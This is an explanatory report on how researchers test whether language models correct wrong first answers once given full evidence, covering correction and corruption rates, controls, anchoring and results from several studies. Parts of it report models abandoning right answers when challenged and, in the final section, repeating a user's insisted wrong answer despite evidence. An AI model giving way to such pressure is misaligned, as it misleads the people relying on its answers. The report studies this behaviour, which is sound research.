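# Self-correction by language models given full evidence after a first answer: what two-stage tests show

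## What is a two-stage test of self-correction?

A two-stage test of self-correction measures whether a language model corrects a wrong first answer after it receives the full evidence. A language model (often "large language model", or LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write more of it; chatbots run on such models. In the first stage, the model answers a question with little or no evidence. In the second, it receives the full evidence, meaning enough material to settle the question, and answers again.

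In an invented example, a model is asked in which present-day country the director of the film *Some Like It Hot* was born. Answering takes three steps: identifying the director, his birthplace, and the country that place now belongs to. At the first stage, the model is given only the fact that Billy Wilder directed the film. This is partial evidence, because it bears on the question but does not settle it. The model has to supply the other two steps from memory, and it answers "Austria", a reasonable guess since Wilder spent much of his youth in Vienna. At the second stage, the model is asked again after also being given the facts that Wilder was born in Sucha, a town then in Austria-Hungary, and that Sucha is now in Poland.

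| First answer | Second answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Poland | The model corrects its error |
| Austria | Austria | The model repeats the same error |
| Austria | Ukraine | The model makes a new error |
| Austria | "It cannot be determined" | The model abstains |
| Poland | Austria | The model loses a right answer |

In the last row, the model's first answer is a lucky guess, and the mention of Austria-Hungary then leads it to a wrong answer. A model may also guess "Poland" and keep it.

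Three rates summarise these outcomes. The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right at the second stage, the corruption rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong, and the persistence rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model repeats unchanged. Some studies don't separate all the possible outcomes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) records only whether each answer is right or wrong, which gives four possible transitions, so two wrong answers in a row count as a "persistent error" even if they differ. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) distinguishes repeating the same error from making a different one and from abstaining.

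The finer sorting helps explain a failure. If the first answer still influenced the model, we would expect it to answer "Austria" again. An answer of "Ukraine" suggests that the model dropped Austria but misread the evidence (Sucha belonged to Galicia, a province now divided between Poland and Ukraine). Both answers are equally useless to a user who wanted the correct one.

### Three meanings of "self-correction"

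Researchers use the term "self-correction" for quite different procedures. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, covers procedures ranging from models rereading their own work to models consulting search engines, running code or receiving the answer key. For this report, it is enough to distinguish them by what the model gets between its two answers: nothing new, a verdict that the answer is wrong, or evidence about the question.

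Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its answer without any new information. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using that review. Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the answer key, which the earlier researchers had used to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. The model therefore had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

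With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They recommended using outside feedback, such as the result of running a program or a search, wherever a valid source exists. Their paper helped shift attention from whether a model can correct an answer by itself to what outside information adds.

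The title includes the word "yet", and the finding concerns models from 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report that a second try with no new information improved results for newer models, most clearly where a model can check a candidate answer against explicit constraints. Zhang tested 29 models and found both gains and losses. Even a successful second try does not show that a model updates on evidence, because the model received no new evidence. Its answer changed because it had more room to compute or because the request to reconsider swayed it.

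Some two-stage tests follow the model's first answer with a verdict on it. *Are You Sure?* (2023) examines what happens to a model's answer when a user challenges it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses a simpler challenge. The model answers a yes-or-no question about an excerpt, then is told that another assistant, in one version a specialist in the field, gave the opposite answer. No citation, statistic or argument accompanies that answer. In a comparison condition, the model gets only a neutral invitation to reflect.

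Suppose a model switches its answer whenever someone objects. On yes-or-no questions, it will correct every wrong answer that draws an objection, but it will also abandon every right answer that draws one. If the researchers object only to wrong answers, the model will look like a perfect self-corrector even though it hasn't weighed any evidence. Switching works less well when there are more than two possible answers, though truthfully telling the model that its answer is wrong still rules out one option.

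New evidence avoids this problem. The facts about Sucha support "Poland" whether the model first answered "Austria" or "Poland". A model that always switches when asked, or always stands firm, would not reach that answer in both cases. It has to use the content of what it reads, so only revision after new evidence tests whether a model updates on evidence.

A model can fail at the second stage because it keeps its first answer despite the new evidence, or because it can't work out the answer from the documents at all. Researchers can check for the second cause with a fresh full-evidence control, in which the same model receives all the evidence at once, with no first answer in its context (the text available to it as it writes). If the model answers "Poland" in the control but "Austria" in the two-stage test, there is reason to suspect that the first answer caused the error. If it fails in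 both, there is little reason to blame the first answer.

#### An objection from fairness

Kamoi and colleagues would consider a two-stage test unfair, at least for some purposes, because it deliberately withholds evidence until after the first answer. They call a test of self-correction "unfair" when the model can use a search engine only for the revision, since the same search could have improved the first answer. In their view, a claim that models can improve their answers by revision has to start from the best first answer the model could have given with all the available resources.

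In a two-stage test, a gain that seems to come from self-correction can instead come from a requirement missing from the first prompt. Huang and colleagues found this problem in an earlier study that asked a model to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that *all* of them had to appear, and revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

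The objection is valid against any claim that answering first and reading later is a good way to get correct answers, because the two-stage procedure would have to beat supplying the evidence at the start. But studying whether a model gives up a poorly supported answer requires a poorly supported answer to begin with. The fresh full-evidence control still matters a great deal, because a rise in accuracy from the first stage to the second mostly reflects the value of the documents.

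### Kinds of first stage

Studies also differ in where the first answer comes from, and this affects what they can test.

In a closed-book first stage, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents supplied. The second stage then tests whether the evidence can override the model's memory. A strength of this design is that the errors are the model's own. This also means that different models fail on different questions, so two models' wrong first answers are not a matched set, and one model may have harder questions to correct.

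Partial evidence creates a subtler conflict. In the Wilder case, the model had a true and relevant fact but filled in the rest incorrectly. Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that one confirmed fact can make a model fill in the rest more confidently than it would with no fact at all. The experiment used three-step questions and compared prompts that supplied different numbers of the intermediate answers, up to three. It did not ask a model to revise, so it bears on how a first answer forms rather than on how a model abandons one. A two-stage test with partial evidence adds the revision and can show whether a model reconsiders a conclusion it drew too early. However, a persistent error is then harder to interpret, since either the first answer or the first piece of evidence may be preventing the correction.

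The third option is to use a replayed answer, which means writing an earlier answer into the conversation as though the model had just given it. This gives the researcher the most control. Pagadala and colleagues combine it with a closed-book stage. They ask each model a question without documents, keep the cases in which it commits to a wrong answer, and later put that answer into a new conversation before the evidence. In some conversations the replayed answer is hedged (in the Wilder case it would be "My best guess is Austria, but I'm not sure"), and in others it is stated without any doubt. In another version, a user insists on the wrong answer instead. The model also gets the same passages without any earlier answer, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the earlier answer.

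Replaying a single sentence as the first answer gives more control, but it leaves out whatever reasoning led the model to that answer. A model might be more or less likely to keep its answer if that reasoning were still in its context. Pagadala and colleagues' main experiment with supplied evidence also starts only from wrong answers, so it cannot measure the corruption rate, which is how often a model changes a right first answer to a wrong one.

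### Anchoring

The tendency to stay too close to a first answer is usually called anchoring, a term from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people make an estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, who then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

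A less famous experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* is closer to a two-stage test, because the anchor was the participants' own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and this partial product is larger in the descending order.

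For language models, anchoring here means that an earlier answer or piece of information influences a later judgement more than its value as evidence justifies. A number from a wheel of fortune is no evidence about the United Nations, but a model's first answer may be some evidence about the correct one. Keeping that answer is sensible if the model is usually right from memory and the new document is vague. Full evidence removes most of this justification. A numerical estimate can move part of the way towards a new value, but a model that has said "Austria" cannot adjust its answer slightly towards Poland and can only keep it or drop it. The term describes a pattern in the answers and does not by itself imply that models and people share a mechanism.

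### Where the situation arises in use

Several common systems end up guessing first and reading afterwards, though few people would design a product to do this. Retrieval systems fetch documents and pass them to a model, which answers from them. In some, the model writes a step of reasoning, the system fetches more documents, and the model continues, repeating the cycle as needed. After the first fetch on a three-step question, the model may have only one of the facts it needs. Lathkar therefore regards such systems as a natural place for premature answers, though a test with GPT-4o did not show the predicted effect.

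Search agents, which are models that decide what to look up and which pages to open, face this problem in conversation. Pagadala and colleagues describe an employee who asks a company's search assistant to check a refund rule after it has given a wrong answer. The assistant may find the right policy but never open it, read the policy but repeat the error, or keep searching until it reaches its limit without giving an answer. Only repeating the error after reading the policy is a failure to revise in the sense of a two-stage test, and a better search engine would not fix it.

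In medicine, a patient's complaint usually comes before the examination, and the examination before the laboratory results. A model that suggests a diagnosis from the complaint alone will already have given an answer when the decisive result arrives. The corruption rate matters as much as the correction rate here, because an incidental late finding should not make the model abandon a sound diagnosis.

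### Open-weight and API models

Studies often divide the models they test into open-weight models and API models. An open-weight model, such as one of the Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. The developer of an API model, such as GPT-4, withholds the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or through hosts the developer has licensed. API stands for "application programming interface", the connection through which one program sends requests to another.

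The names are a little misleading, because many companies also offer open-weight models through an API. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) covers 206 open-weight models. The researchers ran 173 of them on rented hardware and used a hosted API for the other 33, most of which were too large for them to host. All 206 count as open-weight because the term refers to access to the weights, regardless of how a model is queried.

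For a two-stage test, access to the weights mainly gives the researcher control. Pagadala and colleagues ran fixed copies of four open-weight models with their own settings, and another laboratory could in principle load the same copies. The developer of an API model can change what the service runs, which is one reason Huang and colleagues noted that they used GPT-4 on 29 August 2023.

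## How is correction measured, and against what?

The correction rate alone does not determine how many right answers a model ends up with. That also depends on how many answers were right to begin with, and on how many of those the model lost. Let A₁ be the share of right answers at the first stage, A₂ the share at the second stage, c the correction rate and k the corruption rate. A share A₁ of the questions starts out right, and the model keeps a fraction 1 − k of it. The remaining share, 1 − A₁, starts out wrong, and the model corrects a fraction c of it. Adding the two gives the final accuracy:

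A₂ = A₁(1 − k) + (1 − A₁)c

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any test that marks the same questions right or wrong at both stages. The persistence rate does not appear, because a repeated error and a new error lower accuracy equally. It still matters because, of the three rates, it comes closest to measuring whether a first answer has stuck.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions with little evidence and gets 80 right and 120 wrong. After receiving the full evidence, it corrects 78 of the 120 wrong answers, repeats 30 and replaces 12 with new errors. It also changes 4 of the 80 right answers to wrong ones. The correction rate is 78/120, or 65%, the persistence rate is 30/120, or 25%, and the corruption rate is 4/80, or 5%. Final accuracy is therefore 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.77, or 154 right answers out of 200.

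In the fresh full-evidence control, the same model gets 172 questions right.

| Right answers with full evidence | First answer right (80 questions) | First answer wrong (120 questions) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage test | 76 | 78 | 154 (77%) |
| Fresh full-evidence control | 76 | 96 | 172 (86%) |

Accuracy rose from 40% to 77% in the two-stage test, but the model reaches 86% when given the evidence without answering first. Answering first therefore led to a net loss of 18 correct answers, or 9 percentage points, all of it on questions that the model first answered wrongly. On the 80 questions it first answered correctly, the model gets 76 right with or without the first answer, so there is no reason to blame the second stage for the 4 right answers lost.

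Reporting only that the model "corrected 65% of its errors" would leave out most of this. The model failed to correct 42 of its 120 wrong answers, but it also fails on 24 of those 120 questions in the control, so the first answer accounts for a net 18 of the failures, not all 42. If the control had scored 78 on these questions, the first answer would have had no net effect, and the correction rate would still be 65%. The rate also leaves out the questions the model got right at first. If it had changed 40 of those 80 answers to wrong ones instead of 4, its final accuracy would be 59%, with the same correction rate.

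The persistence rate needs the same comparison, because a model with no earlier answer can still answer "Austria" by misreading the documents about Billy Wilder. If the control produced the original wrong answer on 10 of the 120 questions, only about 20 of the 30 repeats would count as evidence of anchoring.

### Gains and losses behind one accuracy figure

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) presents a method based on the two rates. It applies to any model call that turns an existing answer into a new one, whether the call adds documents, another model's solution or only a request to check. The researcher marks the answers to each question before and after the call by the same pass-or-fail rule, and counts corrections and corruptions separately.

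In one experiment, Reitich gave the model Llama 3.2 worked solutions that another model, Mistral, had written for 500 arithmetic problems. With these solutions, Llama solved 32 of the 81 problems it missed unaided but missed 114 of the 419 it solved unaided, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Reitich reversed the roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The correction rate, meaning the share of wrong answers corrected, was substantial in both cases (40% and 80%), but Llama had far fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose.

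A second stage raises accuracy only if the correction rate c is greater than k × A₁/(1 − A₁), where k is the corruption rate and A₁ is the accuracy of the first answers. The correction rate therefore has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate for a model that starts at 75%, and more than 19 times for one that starts at 95%. If the model that starts at 95% changes more than about 5.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses accuracy overall even if it corrects every error. A strong model can therefore look worse at revision than a weak one with the same two rates.

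The rule also shows why a gain in accuracy is an easy standard to meet in most two-stage tests. The model in the worked example starts at 40% and improves if it corrects more than 4 wrong answers, since it loses 4 correct ones. Almost any model will do that when given the full evidence.

Without the paired counts, published totals can be consistent with any correction rate. Reitich reexamined the GPT-4 results of Huang and colleagues, in which the number of right answers on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of review. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to correct, and the totals fit both correcting none of them while losing 8 right answers and correcting all nine while losing 17. In the version that used the answer key, the procedure never revised a right answer, so the rise from 191 to 195 means that GPT-4 made exactly four corrections.

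### Which explanations the controls rule out

Besides the fresh full-evidence control, researchers can use three others to rule out different explanations.

| Control | What the model has in its context | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh full evidence | The question and all the documents, with no earlier answer | The model can't work out the answer from these documents at all |
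| Second try without evidence | The question, its first answer and a request to answer again | Any second try would have changed the answer |
| Neutral text of equal length | The same, plus documents that don't contain the answer | More text of any kind would have changed the answer |
| First answer hidden | Everything from the earlier conversation except the answer, then the full evidence | The way the evidence arrived caused the error, whatever the first answer was |

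Asking the model to answer again without evidence shows how much of the correction rate comes from the request to reconsider. If the model in the worked example corrected 12 of its 120 errors this way, up to 10 percentage points of a 65% correction rate would come from something other than the evidence.

A long document may weaken the first answer's influence by pushing it further back in the context, even if the model learns nothing from the document. To control for this, Pagadala and colleagues used neutral text from search results that contained neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one, and matched its length to the full evidence within 10%. They chose documents likely to be on the same topic, which makes the comparison stricter but less clean, because such documents can still hint at the answer.

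To hide the first answer, the researcher deletes it before the second stage. A language model normally carries nothing from one call to the next except the text in its context, so the deletion removes the answer's influence completely. This control differs from the fresh control when the first stage supplied partial evidence. In the Wilder case, the model would still read first, in a separate turn, that he directed the film. If hiding "Austria" raises accuracy to the level of the fresh control, the first answer was causing the errors. If accuracy stays low, the early piece of evidence or the split conversation is a more likely cause. When the first stage is closed-book, little remains after the deletion, so the two controls are almost the same.

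#### Solving afresh, scaffold and content

None of these controls works properly if the prompts differ in other ways. A second-stage prompt usually invites the model to review an answer, while a fresh prompt just puts the question. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, measured how much this matters when one model revises another's draft with no new evidence. They compared four conditions:

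1. A first model answers the question.
2. A second model receives the question and this draft, and has to review and improve it.
3. The second model receives the question alone.
4. The second model receives the review prompt with an empty draft, which has the right format but no content.

The total gain from revision is the sum of three changes between these conditions. The change from condition 1 to condition 3 measures the effect of solving afresh, since only the model differs. The change from 3 to 4 measures the effect of the scaffold, meaning the review prompt and the format of a draft. The change from 4 to 2 measures the effect of the draft's content.

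Ning and colleagues ran this on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (451 expert-level questions from many fields) and LiveCodeBench (1,054 programming problems). The questions in the first two sets were multiple-choice. In the main setting, a weaker model wrote the draft and a stronger one revised it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Task | Drafting → revising model | Total | Solving afresh | Scaffold | Content |
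|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | +17.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
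| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On the multiple-choice questions, nearly all of the gain came from the stronger model solving the problem from scratch. None of the four content effects on these questions is significantly different from zero. For the second pair on GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, but the revising model did slightly better without the draft, so the rise doesn't show that it found the draft's errors.

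On programming problems, however, the weak drafts did harm, and in the first pair the harm grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the revising model keeps the draft's poor choices, such as how the program reads its input, when it would do better to start again. This resembles anchoring, though the draft came from another model.

The scaffold effect is large on programming tasks. Giving GPT-5-mini a program skeleton that does nothing and asking it to review the skeleton raised its score from 61.1% to 87.0%. Removing the function name from the skeleton hardly changed the result. But the gain could come from either the skeleton or the instruction, because Ning and colleagues changed both together. The review prompt also tells the model to look carefully for errors, while the direct prompt asks only for code.

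In a two-stage test with full evidence, the fresh control needs careful wording. If the second stage tells the model to review its answer and the control only asks the question, the difference in wording could produce a difference in results that looks like an effect of the first answer. Adding a control with the review prompt and an empty first answer would reveal this, but an empty answer is hard to write. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, the empty answer for multiple-choice questions had to end with a letter, which the researchers assigned arbitrarily, so the revising model received a random guess and may sometimes have followed it.

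The content of a draft helps more when the draft is good. When the stronger model wrote and the weaker one revised, content added 14.6 and 26.8 points in the two pairs on GPQA Diamond, and 3.2 and 25.1 on LiveCodeBench. On Humanity's Last Exam it added 12.0 points in one pair and 2.9 in the other, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Even so, revision could lower accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini revised Gemini Flash's answers on GPQA Diamond, the share that were correct fell from 89.9% to 57.6%.

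#### Position as a rival to anchoring

If a model favours whatever comes early in its context, it will seem attached to its first answer because of where the answer appears, not because the model gave it.

Reitich tested this kind of preference with 200 school mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each problem, and Qwen 2.5 chose one of them. Qwen chose the original answer 79.0% of the time when it was listed first. When Reitich shuffled the same four answers, Qwen chose the original only 28.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random choice, but it still chose whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time. Most of its apparent preference for the original answer was therefore a preference for the first answer listed.

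In the original order, the judge had also seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It kept the original answer 92.6% of the time when that answer was right and 40.4% of the time when it was wrong. After the shuffle, these rates were 28.4% and 26.9%.

Shuffling lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems. In 91 of the 200 sets, all four answers were the same, so the choice made no difference. In 81 sets, the answers differed but none improved on the original, and shuffling lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3%. In the remaining 28, the original was wrong and a right answer was available, and shuffling raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3%. The judge's habit had preserved both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses from shuffling nearly cancelled out in the total.

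The judge chose among another model's answers, so this experiment doesn't measure whether a model favors its own. But it does show that a two-stage test needs a way to rule out the effect of position, such as placing the first answer after the evidence in some conversations.

### What a second try does without evidence

The no-evidence baseline varies so much by task that a researcher can't reuse one from another study. Stav and colleagues measured it for five models, or six counting the older version of Gemini Pro used for Humanity's Last Exam. Each model saw its own first answer and decided whether to keep or revise it. On two of the benchmarks, it wrote a critique before deciding. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

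| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (SAT) | +30.3 | +18.0 | +14.1 | +22.2 | +3.0 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | +8.6 | +3.2 | +11.7 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | −1.3 | −0.5 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | +3.0 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +7.0 | +1.2 |

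SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one is straightforward, so a model that checks its answer will notice its mistakes. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all these problems. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the subtasks that two other models had rated as easier to check or as needing more reasoning.

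Some of the 30-point gain on SAT might come from the second prompt's instruction to go through the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacks. Stav and colleagues made sure that the second prompt contained no new facts about the problem, but they did not compare the second answers with fresh attempts given the same instruction.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 22 right answers out of 200 to 27 at the second stage. It corrected 22 wrong answers but lost 17 of its 22 right ones, a corruption rate of 77%. Its second answers were right on 12% of the questions it had first got wrong and on 23% of those it had first got right. This is close to what a new set of guesses would produce, so it would be odd to call the improvement self-correction. Stav and colleagues report the lost answers as 8.5% of all questions, which is accurate but makes the loss seem much smaller.

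Zhang covers more models and finds less benefit. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three tests each. A second try lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (judging whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Most of the changes were small, with a median loss of about 0.6 points on BoolQ and a median gain of about 0.1 on each of the other two tests.

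The exceptions were large. On Corr2Cause, one Qwen coding model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while another's fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. It corrected 381 of its 1,089 errors but changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, Devstral fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, far below chance.

Some of these swings probably don't reflect judgement. In the individual records Zhang could recover, answers that the software could not read were counted as wrong, so a model's accuracy would appear to collapse if it stopped following the required format. Some of the first scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-72B starts at 40.9% on GSM8K, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on school mathematics in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If the first prompt or a length limit cut answers short, a second try could "correct" them just by completing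 them.

Scoring rules can also create stability. OLMo-3-7B got 533 problems right on GSM8K both before and after its second try. Zhang traced this to a rule that kept the first answer unless the model explicitly changed it. The model's output explicitly kept the first answer 869 times, and the rule kept it by default another 432 times. A corruption rate of zero would accurately describe this procedure but provide little information about the model.

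The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ with five versions of the request, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral request to double-check. Pushing harder for a switch produced more harmful changes than helpful ones. A baseline for a two-stage test should therefore use the same request as the evidence condition.

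Models also repeat wrong answers when they receive no new evidence. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, second attempts by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Of the answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were repeats and 28.1% were new errors. A high persistence rate after full evidence is more informative if it exceeds the rate in the fresh control, and less informative if the model seldom changes any of its answers.

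### Sampling noise

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, GPT-5-mini answered the LiveCodeBench problems twice with the same prompt. It solved 644 as the revising model working alone and 627 as the drafting model in the reversed setting, a difference of 1.6 points with no change in the conditions. By comparison, the harmful content effect for that model pair was 3.1 points.

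Small samples make correction harder to measure. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) includes a check on 30 mathematics tasks from a pool of a model's failures. The correction rate was similar in the main run (16.7%) and over five further runs (16.0%), but single runs ranged from 10% to 20%, or from three to six corrections.

In the worked example, the first answer lowered the score by a net 18 questions, or 9 points. The model could have lost 20 questions relative to the control and gained 2, or lost 40 and gained 22, and noise is more likely to produce the second split. If the first answer had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would then occur in about 1 in 8,000 tests, and one at least as uneven as 40 to 22 in about 3 in 100. Researchers therefore need to report gains and losses question by question, and ideally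 run each condition several times. Pagadala and colleagues report the paired counts. For one of their models, Qwen3.5, a confident earlier answer was followed by 10 losses and 10 gains, but they took only one answer per condition, so we can't tell whether these were real effects in both directions or noise.

### Selecting only the wrong answers

A test that starts only from wrong answers cannot measure the corruption rate. Reitich ran one experiment that started only from working programs, 357 in all. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of them when asked to revise them, and 100 when it was also shown another model's attempt. Because every program already worked, this experiment could not measure how often revision fixes wrong answers.

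Selecting only the questions a model first got wrong also means that some corrections are due to luck. If a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, about half of the questions it fails on a first test would come out right if it simply tried again from the beginning. The fresh full-evidence control benefits equally from this luck, so the comparison between the two conditions remains fair, but a correction rate reported without the control doesn't account for it.

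The questions a model first answers wrongly are harder than average for that model. In the worked example, the control scores 95% on the questions first answered rightly and 80% on those first answered wrongly. The 65% correction rate should therefore be compared with the 80%, since comparing it with the overall 86% would exaggerate the effect of the first answer. The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. If so, a lower correction rate could result from better first-stage performance.

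### Counting abstentions

A model that reads the full evidence and replies "It cannot be determined" has dropped its first answer without finding the right one. Researchers disagree about how to score such replies. Pagadala and colleagues keep abstentions and failed responses in the total, so both lower accuracy. Stav and colleagues exclude questions on which the model refused or returned nothing.

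Whether abstentions count in the total can change the correction rate even when the model's behaviour is the same. If the 12 new errors in the worked example had been abstentions, keeping them in the total would give a rate of 78 out of 120, or 65%, while leaving them out would give 78 out of 108, or 72%. With abstentions left out, a model that abstained on every hard question would score higher still. But counting abstentions as wrong answers ignores that a user who hears "I don't know" is usually better off than one who hears "Austria" again. It is safest to keep every question in the total and report abstentions in a separate column.

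Abstentions at the first stage cause a separate problem. If a model first says "I don't know" and then answers correctly after reading the documents, a right-or-wrong score counts this as a correction, even though the model had no answer to give up. A cautious model would then seem better at revising than one that guesses. Pagadala and colleagues avoid this by including only cases where the model first committed to a wrong answer.

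## Do models drop their own wrong answer when full evidence is supplied?

Models usually drop their own wrong answer, though there is one clear exception. Pagadala and colleagues showed four models their own wrong answers, stated with confidence, and then gave them the full evidence. Three of the models answered correctly more than 92% of the time, within about two points of their score when they saw no earlier answer. The fourth, Nemotron, scored 73% without an earlier answer and 57% with one.

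### How the experiment worked

The questions come from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test of search agents that pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. For each question, student annotators marked the documents that support its clues and noted which of these contain the answer (the "gold" documents).

Each of the four models first answered all 830 questions from memory, and the researchers kept the wrong answers for which they could assemble evidence containing the right one. This left 285 questions for Qwen3.5, 523 for Nemotron 3 Nano, 542 for Gemma 4 and 493 for gpt-oss-120b, a total of 1,843 model-question pairs covering 709 different questions. In one pair, Nemotron answered "Field Museum of Natural History" when the right answer was the Fort Smith Museum of History. All four models are open-weight, so the results may not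 carry over to API models.

The researchers then asked the model each question again. The conversation either contained no earlier answer or included the wrong one in one of three forms: a hedged guess by the model, a confident answer by the model ("The answer is Austria", in the Billy Wilder case), or an insistent claim by a user ("I'm certain the answer is Austria. Please confirm it").

The model also received either no further text, neutral text, partial evidence or full evidence. Partial evidence was made up of passages from supporting documents that lack the answer. Full evidence, which Pagadala and colleagues call "complete", drew on all the supporting documents and included the answer. It was at most 3,000 words long, and the partial and neutral texts were about the same length.

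Crossing four presentations with four kinds of material gives 16 combinations. The researchers did not rerun the combination with no earlier answer and no evidence, because it is the original closed-book question. Some questions also had no usable partial or neutral text. That left 26,665 conditions, with one response each.

The fresh full-evidence control gives models the full evidence with no earlier answer. The study needs this control because the researchers checked only that the answer appears somewhere in the supplied text, not that the passages prove every step towards it. Three of the models score between 94% and 97% in the control, so the text is nearly always enough for them.

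### Results with full evidence

The table gives the percentage of right answers when the model has the full evidence.

| Model | No earlier answer | Confident wrong answer | User insists on wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Every first answer in this experiment was wrong, so the share of right answers after a confident first answer is also the correction rate. Gemma corrected 95.4% of its errors and repeated 0.6%. Qwen3.5 did equally well whether or not it could see its own wrong answer. A wrong first answer is a minor problem for these models once they have the full evidence, and the same is true of gpt-oss as long as no user is insisting.

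Nearly all of these corrections were due to the evidence. After a confident first answer, Gemma scored 95.2 points higher with the full evidence than with neutral text, so it got almost nothing right with neutral text. The same is true of the other three models. The next table gives the persistence rate (%) after a confident first answer.

| Model | No evidence | Neutral text | Partial evidence | Full evidence |
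|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 94.8 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.6 | 63.0 | 35.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 95.4 | 37.9 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 96.6 | 88.9 | 75.3 | 27.5 |

Gemma and Qwen3.5 repeated their first answers much less often when given neutral text, even though the text didn't supply a better answer. Often they abstained instead. Gemma abstained less when its own confident first answer was included. Of the 383 questions on which it abstained with neutral text alone, it still abstained on 190 when that answer was added, but gave the wrong answer on 160. So when evidence is weak, an earlier answer can do harm by leading a model to answer wrongly instead of abstaining, even if the model readily drops the same answer when the evidence settles the question.

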